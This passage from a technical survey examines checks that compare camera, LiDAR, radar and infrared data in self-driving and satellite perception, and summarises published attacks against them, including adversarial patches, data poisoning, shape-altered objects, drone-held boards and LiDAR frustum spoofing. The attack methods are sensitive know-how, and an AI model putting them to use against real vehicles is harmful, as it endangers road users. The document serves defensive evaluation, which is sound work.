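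The detector Aion compares the contents of the recordings instead of relying on their timestamps. It trains a network to turn each camera image and each LiDAR scan into a list of numbers, so that recordings of the same moment get similar lists. Aion then fills a w × w table with the similarity between each of the last w camera images and each of the last w LiDAR scans. If the sensors are synchronized, the high values lie on the diagonal.

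Dynamic time warping then finds the path through the table with the highest total similarity. The anomaly score is w minus that total. Suppose w is 5, and an ideal network gives a similarity of 1 to matching moments and 0 to all others. With synchronised sensors, the path includes five matches and the score is 0. If the LiDAR is two frames late, only three camera images in the window have a matching scan, so the highest total is 3 and the score is 2.

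Aion's AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. A version of the paper accepted for a 2026 conference replaces the path search with a classifier trained only on genuine similarity tables. Its AUC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes against constant delays, but 0.92 and 0.88 against random ones, which look more like ordinary timing errors. Neither version reports a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The delays were constant or random, with no attacker tuning them to evade the detector, and the researchers warn that adaptive attacks may defeat this kind of detection.

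Aion cannot reliably detect an equal delay on both sensors, because the images and scans still match. But a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay. To detect the delay, the software needs a reference outside the two streams. Shahriar and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed timestamps and comparisons with the car's own motion sensors.

### Several tasks on one image

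Some checks need no extra sensor. They run two or more models with different tasks on the same camera image and compare the results. This adds no new measurement of the scene. If the back of a van carries a life-size photograph of a pedestrian, one model may draw a box around the person and another may trace the outline, and their results will agree. LiDAR would show a flat surface. These checks are more useful when an attack changes the pixels in a way that affects the models differently.

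*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example. A single network estimated the distance of every pixel and labelled it as road, car, building and so on (segmentation). In an undisturbed image, the edge of a car should appear in the photograph, the distance map and the labels. The check compared the edges in each pair of these three and raised an alarm if at least two pairs agreed too little.

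The researchers set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 5 per cent and tested the check on KITTI and on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The following results are for projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a model's error. Here it targeted both tasks, and the adaptive version also tried to keep the edges consistent. Strength measures the typical change to a pixel:

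| Share of attacks detected | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary attack | 6% | 6% | 26% | 74% | 98% | 93% |
| KITTI, adaptive attack | 5% | 8% | 28% | 77% | 96% | 94% |
| Cityscapes, ordinary attack | 9% | 39% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Cityscapes, adaptive attack | 11% | 38% | 83% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The adaptive attacker knew everything about the network and the check, but gained almost nothing by trying to keep the edges consistent. Klingner and colleagues suggest that it is hard to ruin the network's output while preserving its edges.

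An attacker could evade the check more often by making smaller changes. At strength 1, the check flagged attacked images hardly more often than it would flag clean ones. PGD attacks of strength 4 or less could badly mislead the network and still often escaped detection on KITTI. The check also responded to harmless disturbances such as random noise, which at strength 16 set it off every time on both datasets. An alarm therefore shows that something has disturbed the image, but not that someone did it on purpose.

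In August 2026, Chen and his colleagues compared a model that draws boxes around objects with one that traces their outlines. They tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 images from BDD100K, another driving dataset, attacking one model at a time with PGD. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. They reported no detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

They then tried two stronger attackers. A joint attack aimed to fool both models, while an adaptive attack also tried to make their outputs agree. For one pair, the results were as follows, where accuracy is mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100 and C is the consistency score defined earlier:

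| Images | C | Accuracy of boxes | Accuracy of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Attack on boxes only | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on outlines only | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |

The adaptive attack made both models almost useless and restored about half of the lost agreement. The check still had an AUC of 0.95 when the attack gave the most weight to agreement. Chen and his colleagues say that the attack has room for improvement, so a better one might lower the AUC further.

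Pairs of models with similar designs detected attacks best. They agreed closely on clean images, and an attack on one usually caused errors in the other too, but the errors were different. Models with different designs agreed less on clean images and kept more of that agreement under attack, which made clean and attacked images harder to tell apart.

The best pair of models for detecting an attack may be a poor one for deciding what to do next. In one test with two similar models, an attack on the box model cut its accuracy from 30.2 to 0.18 and the outline model's from 19.8 to 1.5. Their disagreement revealed the attack, but neither model gave the car a usable answer. Under the same attack, the accuracy of an outline model with a different design fell from 21.0 to 9.4.

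## Why combining sensors in one model is not a check

Many recognition systems use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate and usually makes recognition more accurate. A fusion model normally returns only that estimate, so an attack on one sensor can change it without any sign that the sensors disagreed. Even so, engineers widely regard fusion as a defence against attacks because data from one sensor can confirm or correct data from another, according to *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023).

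### Ways to combine channels

Designs differ in how much the software processes each channel before combining it with the others. "Features" are the intermediate numbers a neural network calculates to reach its answer.

| Design | What the software combines | What is left to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | raw readings, such as colour and near-infrared images stacked into one four-layer picture | only the raw readings |
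| Mid-level fusion | features from separate branches, partway through the network | internal features of each branch |
| Late fusion | features from separate branches, just before the final decision | internal features, but no separate answers |
| Rule-based merging | finished detections from separate models | a full set of detections for each sensor |

The names for types of sensor fusion vary. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, also count merging finished predictions as late fusion.

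Rule-based merging does not flag disagreement by itself either. For example, a camera model might give a pedestrian a score of 0.1 and a LiDAR model 0.8, when the threshold for accepting a detection is 0.5. A rule that accepts an object if either sensor detects it keeps the pedestrian. A rule that requires both sensors drops the pedestrian, and so does a rule that averages the scores, since the average is 0.45. None of these rules records that the scores were far apart. But both scores are still available, so a designer can add a separate disagreement score without changing either model. Cheng and colleagues noted that two openly available driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, merged finished detections, while most new research models combined features because this made them more accurate.

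### What a combined score leaves out

A simple fusion model could add up the evidence from two channels:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model computes the score s = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, where x₁ is the camera's evidence for a pedestrian and x₂ is the LiDAR's, each from 0 to 1. The model reports a pedestrian if s is above 0.5. A real pedestrian with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8 gets a score of 0.86. If an adversarial patch lowers x₁ to 0.1, the score falls to 0.38 and the model misses the pedestrian, even though the LiDAR evidence has not changed.

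A separate check could raise an alarm whenever x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.4. The difference is 0.1 without the patch and 0.7 with it. To hide this pedestrian through the camera alone, the attacker has to lower x₁ to 0.3 or less. That makes the difference at least 0.5, so every successful attack of this kind would set off the alarm.

The combined score cannot show whether the sensors disagree, because it can be the same when they agree and when they don't. A bush that looks slightly like a person in both sensors' data, with x₁ = x₂ = 0.38, also scores 0.38. Changing the weights only changes which sensor's errors affect the score most. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the pedestrian still scores 0.56 when x₁ falls to zero, but an attack that lowers x₂ to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.34.

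Cheng and colleagues show that the same problem can arise in real fusion networks, which have many features and layers. If a layer computes each fused feature as a weighted sum of its inputs, changing one camera feature by Δ shifts every fused feature by Δ times the weight connecting the two. The change then spreads through the rest of the network. Internal features often have no upper limit, so one very large value can outweigh several ordinary ones.

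Training a model for accuracy does not teach it to report conflicts between channels. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the model's answers, and that error does not depend on whether the channels agree. In ordinary recordings, most conflicts have harmless causes such as darkness, so the model makes fewer errors if it learns to resolve them and give one answer. A designer who wants the model to report conflicts has to add that goal to the training.

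### Colour and near-infrared images

Two studies from 2023 tested fusion models that combine colour and near-infrared (NIR) images. In *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify an aircraft's role, such as fighter or large civil transport, from a satellite image. Some networks used only colour, some used only NIR, and others combined the two by early or late fusion. All were between 91.8 and 92.5 per cent accurate.

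To find out how much each fusion model used the NIR band, the researchers shuffled the NIR images, so that the colour image of one aircraft came with the NIR image of another. They then measured the relative loss of accuracy:

(A − A′) / A

where A is the normal accuracy and A′ the accuracy after shuffling. If accuracy fell from 92 to 69 per cent, for example, the score would be 0.25. The early-fusion models turned out to depend more on colour and the late-fusion models more on NIR. A possible reason is that colour supplies three of the four layers in the early-fusion input, whereas late fusion gives each type of image 512 features.

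The pattern was different for networks that label every pixel of a satellite image as building, foliage, water and so on. Both designs depended more on colour than on NIR, late fusion even more than early fusion. Damaging only the colour images, for example with simulated blur or noise, hurt these networks almost as much as damaging all the images, so the clean NIR band did little to compensate. Godfrey and colleagues trained only one such network of each design, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. Their tasks were also easy to solve with colour alone. Even so, a buyer cannot tell from a model's accuracy how much it uses an extra band, or assume that late fusion uses it more.

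Shuffling would also be a useful first test for a separate cross-channel check. Each shuffled pair shows two different aircraft, so a check that compares their outlines should raise an alarm on most pairs, whereas the classifier only outputs a role.

Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, studied data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The attacks discussed so far instead alter the input to a finished model. They poisoned 10 per cent of the training images. In two versions of the attack, they added a small black line or square and relabelled the foliage in those images as buildings, so that the same mark would later make the model mistake foliage for buildings. In a third, they replaced the pixels of buildings with a picture of foliage and kept the label "building".

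The attack success rate is the share of targeted pixels that the model labelled as buildings:

| Attack | NIR only | Colour only | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 92.1% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Square | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Foliage picture | 88.9% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Adding NIR to colour clearly did not protect the models. Bishoff and colleagues also conclude that the fusion models were the least robust, but their results support this only weakly. The models' attack success rates differ by at most 2.2 percentage points in any row of the results. Late fusion ties for the lowest attack success rate with the square, and early fusion does slightly better than colour alone against the foliage picture. The team retrained the colour model five times to see how much its ordinary accuracy varied, but did not report how much attack success varied.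 The results are also weak evidence about attacks on one band of a model that has already been trained, because poisoning need not make the bands conflict.

The extra band did help against simulated haze. The average intersection over union was 0.47 for colour alone, 0.53 for late fusion and 0.61 for early fusion. But NIR alone scored higher still, at 0.67. For water, NIR alone scored 0.82 and early fusion only 0.25. The fusion models had the same NIR images and would have scored higher if they had ignored the hazy colour ones. The simulated haze was thinner in NIR, as real haze is, which gave that band an advantage.

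### Attacks on camera and LiDAR models

Early studies of driving models disagreed about whether fusion helps against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared fusion models with camera-only and LiDAR-only models. On undisturbed recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, early fusion had a mean average precision of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera-only model and 0.238 for the LiDAR-only model. When the researchers attacked one sensor, the fusion models usually remained more accurate than the model that used only that sensor. This is a real benefit, but it does not alert the car to the attack.

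Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Training the early-fusion model on attacks that altered the whole camera image cut its precision on clean images from 0.361 to 0.200. Training against attacks on one sensor could also make a model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both sensors reduced these problems but made the models only slightly more robust.

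Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, simulated an object on the roof of a car. It always appeared in both the camera image and the LiDAR scan, but the researchers optimised it to mislead the fusion model through the image features, the LiDAR features or both. An attack succeeded if the model no longer detected the car or reported an object that did not exist. The team used KITTI and a larger driving dataset called XENITH:

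| Model and attack | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, random object | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Fusion, attack through LiDAR features | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Fusion, attack through image features | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Fusion, attack through both | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| LiDAR-only model, attack on LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |

On XENITH, adding a camera halved the success of attacks through LiDAR, but attacks through the image features were much more effective. Targeting the LiDAR features as well added almost nothing. On KITTI, the fusion model was about as vulnerable overall as the LiDAR-only one.

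The attack sometimes created false objects far from the car. The fusion model assigns image features to LiDAR points, and two objects that are far apart on the road can be next to each other in the image. A small error can therefore attach the rooftop object's features to a distant point. Adversarial training, combined with filtering disturbances out of the image features, reduced the share of hidden cars on XENITH from 43.2 to 3.6 per cent. The share of attacks that created false objects fell much less, from 11.8 to 7.5 per cent. Tu and colleagues warn that such training may not protect against other kinds of attack.

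Cheng and colleagues then attacked six fusion models through the camera alone. In these models the camera seemed to matter less than LiDAR. In its developers' tests, one of them, BEVFusion-PKU, had reached a mean average precision of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with the camera alone.

A simulated patch on the road nevertheless cut this model's precision from 0.824 to 0.353 on the scenes the researchers selected, although the LiDAR data stayed the same. The precision of a related model, BEVFusion-MIT, fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The patch had almost no effect on the other four models. The two vulnerable models used image networks that combine information from the whole picture, so a patch on the road could affect their detection of a pedestrian some distance from it. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a network that concentrates on small neighbourhoods,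 the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

Patches on the target object worked against all six models. They lowered the target's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 and left other objects almost unaffected.

The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the model. The road patch was made for a particular place where the car stood still, and it had almost no effect from 10 metres away. In a test with a printed patch, the researchers photographed three people in the same positions as pedestrians in an existing recording, then combined the photographs with the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers did not test the attack on a moving car.

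### Fusion models tested in 2026

Two recent studies found that models differ in which sensor influences them most. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published tests of five models that combine a camera with radar. They disturbed one sensor at a time, using blur and lens distortion for the camera, and missing, false or misplaced points for the radar. None of these disturbances required knowledge of the model.

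Strong vertical blur reduced the mean average precision of both object detectors by about 25 per cent and increased the average error of two of the three distance-estimation models more than fourfold. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points reduced the detectors' precision by about 3 per cent, and even the strongest errors in radar distance reduced it by only 4 per cent in one detector and 8 per cent in the other. These results show that the detectors made little use of radar. They do not prove that radar is harder to attack, because there is no common scale for the strength of blur and of missing radar points.

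This is partly because such detectors commonly look for possible objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match one, as Zhou and colleagues explain. This removes many false radar points. But if an attack hides a car from the camera, the detector may also discard that car's radar points, which are the evidence a cross-channel check needs. The researchers recommend explicitly checking whether the sensors are consistent and estimating how reliable each one is.

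LiDAR had more influence in a model called LoGoNet, which combines it with a camera. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested LoGoNet and eight LiDAR-only detectors against simulated laser attacks. One kind of attack removed most of the LiDAR points around a real vehicle, and another added the points of a vehicle that was not there. The following ranges cover six versions of each attack:

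| Detector | Real vehicle missed | False vehicle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LoGoNet, camera and LiDAR | 68–100% | 11–37% |
| CenterPoint, LiDAR only | 77–100% | 10–32% |
| DSVT, LiDAR only | 71–100% | 12–37% |
| PTT, LiDAR over 32 frames | 50–99% | 14–50% |

The camera data remained intact, but LoGoNet did little better than the LiDAR-only models that also used a single scan. PTT, which used earlier scans instead of a camera, missed fewer real vehicles but accepted more false ones. The test counted a vehicle as missed if no predicted box had an intersection over union of at least 0.7 with the correct one, so some "missed" vehicles may have been detected but with a badly placed box. LoGoNet was the only fusion model in the test and dates from 2023, so its results may not hold for newer designs. They still show why a buyer should ask for tests that disturb each sensor separately.

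### Training a model to find the odd channel out

A designer can train a fusion model to detect disagreement between its inputs. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, did this for models with three inputs. They added a small network that compares the features from the three channels and estimates the probability that each channel is inconsistent with the other two, and the probability that all three are consistent.

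The model also has four ways of combining the features. Three of them leave out one channel each, and the fourth uses them all. If e₁ to e₄ are their results and p₁ to p₄ the matching probabilities, the final features are

z = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + p₄e₄

If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the camera is the odd one out and 0.1 that nothing is wrong, 90 per cent of the weight goes to the combination without the camera. During training, the researchers attacked one channel at a time, so they knew which channel the network should identify as the odd one out, as well as the correct labels for the objects in the scene.

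On KITTI, the inputs were a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. The average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows. The last column shows how often the small network correctly identified the attacked channel or, in the first row, correctly found no attack:

| Attacked channel | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Correct identification |
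|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | 96.2% |
| Colour image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 93.5% |
| LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 98.2% |
| Depth from two cameras | 3.6 | 89.8 | 98.0% |

Ordinary fusion failed even though two of its three inputs were undisturbed. An earlier method that learned how much weight to give each channel reached only 42 to 57, even though it was trained on the same kind of attacks. The attacks on the odd-one-out model were designed with full knowledge of the defence.

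The small network can also serve as a cross-channel check if the designer passes its probabilities to the rest of the system. On the KITTI dataset, it wrongly flagged a channel in 3.8 per cent of clean cases. Yang and colleagues also compared the outputs of separate models, such as the positions of their boxes. That method raised false alarms in 8.1 per cent of clean cases and identified the attacked channel less often. Internal features may therefore contain evidence that a comparison of boxes misses, but using them requires access to the model and further training.

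The method depends on how much information the channels share. In a test on kitchen videos with images, motion and sound as inputs, the network wrongly flagged a channel in 33.2 per cent of clean cases. A sound may fit many different images, so there is less to compare. Comparing only two channels can reveal a conflict but usually cannot identify the false channel, so the method needs at least three.

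Yang and colleagues changed the data digitally and attacked only one channel at a time. A patch on a real car may affect more than one. On KITTI, both the colour image and one of the depth maps come from cameras, so the same patch could disturb two of the three channels and make LiDAR the one that disagrees.

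## Testing the check against inputs made to fool every sensor

An attacker can try to affect every channel at once, either with one object that misleads all the sensors or with separate false signals that match each other. If this works, the check may have no disagreement to find.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test starts with genuine scenes, including some recorded at night, in rain and with the sensors slightly misaligned. The testers fix the alarm threshold at a level that gives a false positive rate an operator could accept, for example 1 per cent. They then tell the attacker how the model and the check work, including the threshold. An attack succeeds only if the model makes the error the attacker wants and no alarm sounds.

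Suppose the testers try two attacks on the same 100 scenes:

| Attack | Model errs | Model errs and no alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | 90 | 9 |
| Adapted to the check | 60 | 42 |

The adapted attack fools the model less often, but it succeeds in 42 scenes, compared with 9 for the other attack. A test that counted only the model's errors would wrongly rank the adapted attack as weaker.

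An adaptive attacker can look for the input x that maximises

E(x) − λ · max(0, s(x) − τ)

Here E measures how badly the model errs, s is the check's disagreement score, τ is the alarm threshold, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. The second term is zero whenever s is below τ, so the attacker only has to keep the disagreement between channels within the threshold. Testers should try several values of λ and several kinds of attack, because a poorly tuned attack makes the check look better than it is.

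The NIST taxonomy cites two studies of broken defences that show how much it matters to test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated detectors by including each one in the attack's objective. The detectors relied on features of existing attacks, which new attacks could avoid. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Klingner and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, ran adaptive attacks on explicit checks, but those checks compared several results from one camera image rather than data from different sensors.

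The test also needs controls, such as ordinary traffic cones and false LiDAR points without a matching camera image. If the model often misses ordinary cones, an attack that hides a specially shaped cone is less effective than its success rate suggests. If the false points fool the model just as well without the image, the attack shows little about systems that use both sensors.

An attack that hides an object from both the camera and LiDAR models defeats a check that compares only their detections, because there is no detection of that object to compare. If the object is a pedestrian, a check that also uses raw measurements might still detect a solid cluster of laser points on the road. To create a false object, the attacker has to supply evidence in both channels that matches in position, size and distance.

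### Real paints against a cloud detector

Some satellites carry software that recognises cloudy pictures and discards them to save bandwidth. Anyone who made clear ground look cloudy to this software could stop the satellite from sending pictures of it. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues tested whether a painted pattern could do this. They rebuilt a detector designed for the European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 mission. The detector uses three of the 13 bands that the Sentinel-2A satellite records, two at the blue end of the spectrum and one in the near-infrared.

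The team measured the reflectance of 80 exterior paints and calculated how bright each would appear in the 13 bands in sunlight. If c₁ to c₈₀ are the paints' readings, each pixel of the pattern had to be a mixture

p = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a₈₀c₈₀

where no share a is negative and the shares add up to 1. Suppose there are only two paints. One reads 0.1 in blue and 0.2 in near-infrared, and the other reads 0.6 and 0.7. Equal shares give 0.35 and 0.45, but no mixture gives 0.6 in blue and 0.2 in near-infrared. The attacker can therefore produce only some combinations of readings. Paints stirred together do not follow this formula exactly, but separate painted areas within one pixel do, and each pixel here is 20 metres wide.

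Du and colleagues then searched for the pattern that most strongly biased the detector towards "cloudy". They placed it digitally in 400 clear scenes, all of which the detector had labelled correctly without it:

| Restrictions on the pattern | Clear scenes labelled cloudy |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 88% |
| Mixtures close to a single measured paint | 81% |
| The same, and blends into hills in visible light | 72% |
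| The same, and blends into desert in visible light | 63% |

Visible camouflage probably weakens the attack because blue light affects both what a person sees and what the detector measures. Even so, the pattern that blended into the desert fooled the detector in most scenes.

The researchers did not add an explicit cross-band check. Their most effective defence was a detector that used all 13 bands. When they optimised a new pattern against it, with realistic paints but no visible camouflage, the pattern succeeded in only 4 per cent of the scenes. A larger network alone helped much less. Two larger networks that still used three bands mislabelled 62 and 75 per cent of scenes with patterns made for them.

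Du and colleagues suggest that it is harder to bias 13 bands at once. The band near 1.38 micrometres may be especially hard to fake from the ground because water vapour absorbs most of the sunlight at that wavelength before it reaches the surface, while high clouds reflect it. The result is encouraging because the attacker knew the model, but a better search might find a more effective pattern.

Nobody painted the pattern, which would cover four square kilometres at full size. Dividing the same area into four squares cut the success rate from 81 to 38 per cent when the squares were close together, and to 13 per cent when they were further apart.

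### Patches for visible and thermal cameras

Ordinary paint mainly changes reflected light, so it offers less control over a thermal image. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) relied on an object's outline, which both visible-light and thermal cameras record. They used patches of white insulating material, which contrast with clothing in visible light and look cool against a warm body in thermal images. They then ran a search to find the patch outlines that best hid the wearer.

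The attack targeted a pair of person detectors, one for each kind of image, with no check between them. It counted as a success only if both missed the person. In 120 pairs of images, simulated patches succeeded 73 per cent of the time against YOLOv3 detectors and 69 per cent against Faster R-CNN detectors. Against YOLOv3, patches in ordinary shapes such as circles and squares succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

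At each step, the search scored an outline by its effect on whichever detector was harder to fool. When the researchers used the sum of the two effects instead, success against YOLOv3 fell from 73 to 51 per cent. A sum allows a strong effect on one camera to make up for a weak effect on the other, but an attacker has to fool both.

A check that compared only whether each detector found a person would have raised no alarm whenever the patch fooled both detectors, but it could have raised one when the patch fooled only one. A check on the raw thermal image might also have found a warm, person-shaped area where neither detector reported anyone.

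The patches also worked on real people. With the person facing the cameras indoors, both detectors failed in 73.5 per cent of about 200 video frames. The failure rate fell to 46.5 per cent at an angle of 30 degrees, and to 57 per cent outdoors. A check that combines many frames could therefore work better than one that treats each frame separately. Training the detectors on attacked images reduced the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 in simulation from 73 to 50 per cent.

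Later designs try to control the thermal image in other ways. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a coloured board and a network that predicts how its colours will look in infrared, so that one pattern can target both cameras. This limits the attacker, because changing a colour for the visible camera also changes the thermal image. The attack targets detectors and has no separate step for passing a cross-channel check.

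Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, argue that patterns based on temperature fail when the sunlight, wind or air temperature changes. Their patch combines materials that emit different amounts of heat at the same temperature. They model the power emitted per square metre as

j = εσT⁴

where ε is the material's emissivity (its emission as a fraction of a perfect emitter's), σ is a physical constant and T is the absolute temperature. If the whole patch warms evenly, every part becomes brighter by the same factor and the pattern remains.

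This formula leaves out reflected heat, which Huang and colleagues mention but treat as less important. An opaque material that emits less heat also reflects more from its surroundings. If the surroundings have an absolute temperature T₀, the difference between two materials is

(ε₁ − ε₂) · σ · (T⁴ − T₀⁴)

With emissivities of 0.90 and 0.15, a patch at 30 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the difference is about 45 watts per square metre. Without reflection, it would be about 358. The pattern disappears if the patch and its surroundings are at the same temperature, so the patch still depends on the weather. Huang and colleagues report that it deceived detectors in simulated scenes. They optimised it to lower the detectors' confidence but did not require it to pass an explicit check.

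*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents CamoShift, a different kind of attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images. CamoShift uses natural-looking camouflage and disrupts the spatial alignment between the two images. The misalignment may confuse a fusion model, but it might also trigger an alarm in a check that measures alignment.

### Objects that hide from a car's sensors

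*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. Only seven attacked sensor fusion. Others recommended fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack.

That recommendation assumes that at least one sensor will be unaffected. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with a method called MSF-ADV. An object's shape affects both its photograph and its laser points, so they altered the shapes of three kinds of object, including a traffic cone, until neither sensor's model recognised them. The attacker needed full knowledge of both models.

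The team targeted the rule-based merging in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, and tested each kind of object in 100 KITTI scenes. Both sensors' models missed the simulated objects in more than 91 per cent of cases. By comparison, random changes of a similar size hid the cone in only 8 per cent.

For a physical test, the researchers printed an altered cone at about 15 per cent of full size and placed it at 20 spots on a model road. The camera and LiDAR models both missed it at 18 spots but detected an ordinary cone at 19. With a second LiDAR model, the attack succeeded at 17 spots and the system detected the ordinary cone at 16. The team also tested a full-size altered cube on a real road, but only with LiDAR. The model detected it in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

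Cao and colleagues tested several defences, but none explicitly checked the sensors against each other. The best defence, a filter that smoothed the inputs, reduced the attack's success rate to 66 per cent. The attacker had not adapted to the filter, and they note that adaptive attacks can bypass all four kinds of input filtering they tested. An attacker who did adapt may therefore succeed more than 66 per cent of the time.

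A check on finished detections would also have failed here, because both models reported nothing. But a solid object still reflects laser pulses even if the model does not recognise its shape, so the car could test whether anything is on the road without identifying it. Such a test might also react to a plastic bag or a pile of leaves. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, but warn that an object's shape can affect it too.

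Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, then attacked all three sensors. They placed small boards with a colour pattern and a smooth metal surface between the self-driving car and the vehicle they wanted to hide. The metal deflects part of the radar signal, so the echo from the vehicle becomes too weak to detect. The boards also change the camera image and the pattern of laser points.

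In the road test, two drones held the boards in position while the car approached from 30 metres to 5 metres. Each sensor had its own recognition software, and these are the shares of frames in which it detected the vehicle:

| Test | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without boards, 343 frames | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| With boards, 351 frames | 7% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

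Zhu and colleagues therefore report a success rate of 90 per cent. They used no cross-channel check, but neither comparing the finished detections nor voting on them would have helped in those frames, because all three results missed the vehicle.

The sensors disagreed in the other 10 per cent of frames, because radar never detected the vehicle. But they also disagreed in 3 to 4 per cent of the frames without boards, so a simple check would have raised an alarm only about three times as often during the attack as in normal driving.

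Most of these alarms would also have come late. None of the sensors detected the vehicle from 30 to 15 metres away. At least one detected it in 5 per cent of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24 per cent between 10 and 5 metres. Zhu and colleagues point out that 10 metres can be less than the braking distance, and that tracking software may discard such brief detections as false alarms.

Attacks designed for fewer sensors were much less effective. The team tested an earlier kind of attack, a specially shaped object on the vehicle's roof, on 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar. The camera detected the vehicle in only 1 per cent of scenes and LiDAR in 51 per cent, but radar detected it in every scene, so an explicit check would have found an obvious conflict. The boards, which were designed to fool all three sensors, hid the vehicle in 94 per cent of the scenes. Retraining the recognition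 models reduced this to 50 per cent.

The position of the boards was critical. When the researchers placed them at random and optimised only their other properties, the success rate in the KITTI scenes was 1 per cent.

### False signals that match

An attacker can also send false signals directly to a sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied laser pulses that make a LiDAR record points where there is nothing. In its simulations, three of four fusion models generally accepted a false car in less than 5 per cent of attempts when the attacker placed it without regard to the camera image. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

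The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car, in what they call a frustum attack. A single camera shows an object's direction but does not measure its distance, so the image of the real car can seem to confirm laser points in front of or behind it. In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 laser points. Adding 20 false points, centred about 7 metres behind the car, made a fusion model report it at the wrong distance.

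The team simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven models. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one setting created a false object. Unlike an ordinary attack success rate, this result counts the best of many attempts on the same scene. At 35 metres, the best setting also hid about half of the real cars from all but one of the models. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model or access to the camera. In a physical demonstration, a laser device placed points at chosen distances behind a car, but the team had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the device and the car moving.

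Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the frustum attack against three defences that check whether LiDAR data is physically plausible, for instance by looking for points that seem to pass through a solid object. The attack evaded all three. The researchers discussed LIFE, a defence that explicitly compares camera and LiDAR data, but did not run it. Duke University's web page about the project, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, also presents the evasion of LIFE only as something the work suggests.

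A check that compares how much boxes overlap in the image might miss the attack. Suppose the real car is 20 metres away and a false car of the same size is 27 metres away in the same direction. In the image, the false car's box is 20/27 as wide and as high as the real car's. If it lies entirely inside the real car's box, the intersection over union is (20/27)², or 0.55, which passes a threshold of 0.5.

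Comparing distances would work better. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, as in the earlier example, a difference of 7 metres adds 12.25 to the disagreement score. If errors are normally distributed, fewer than one genuine car in 2,000 would score higher than that. A second camera or a radar could provide another estimate. If the model reports nothing at the real car's position, the laser points there are a further warning.

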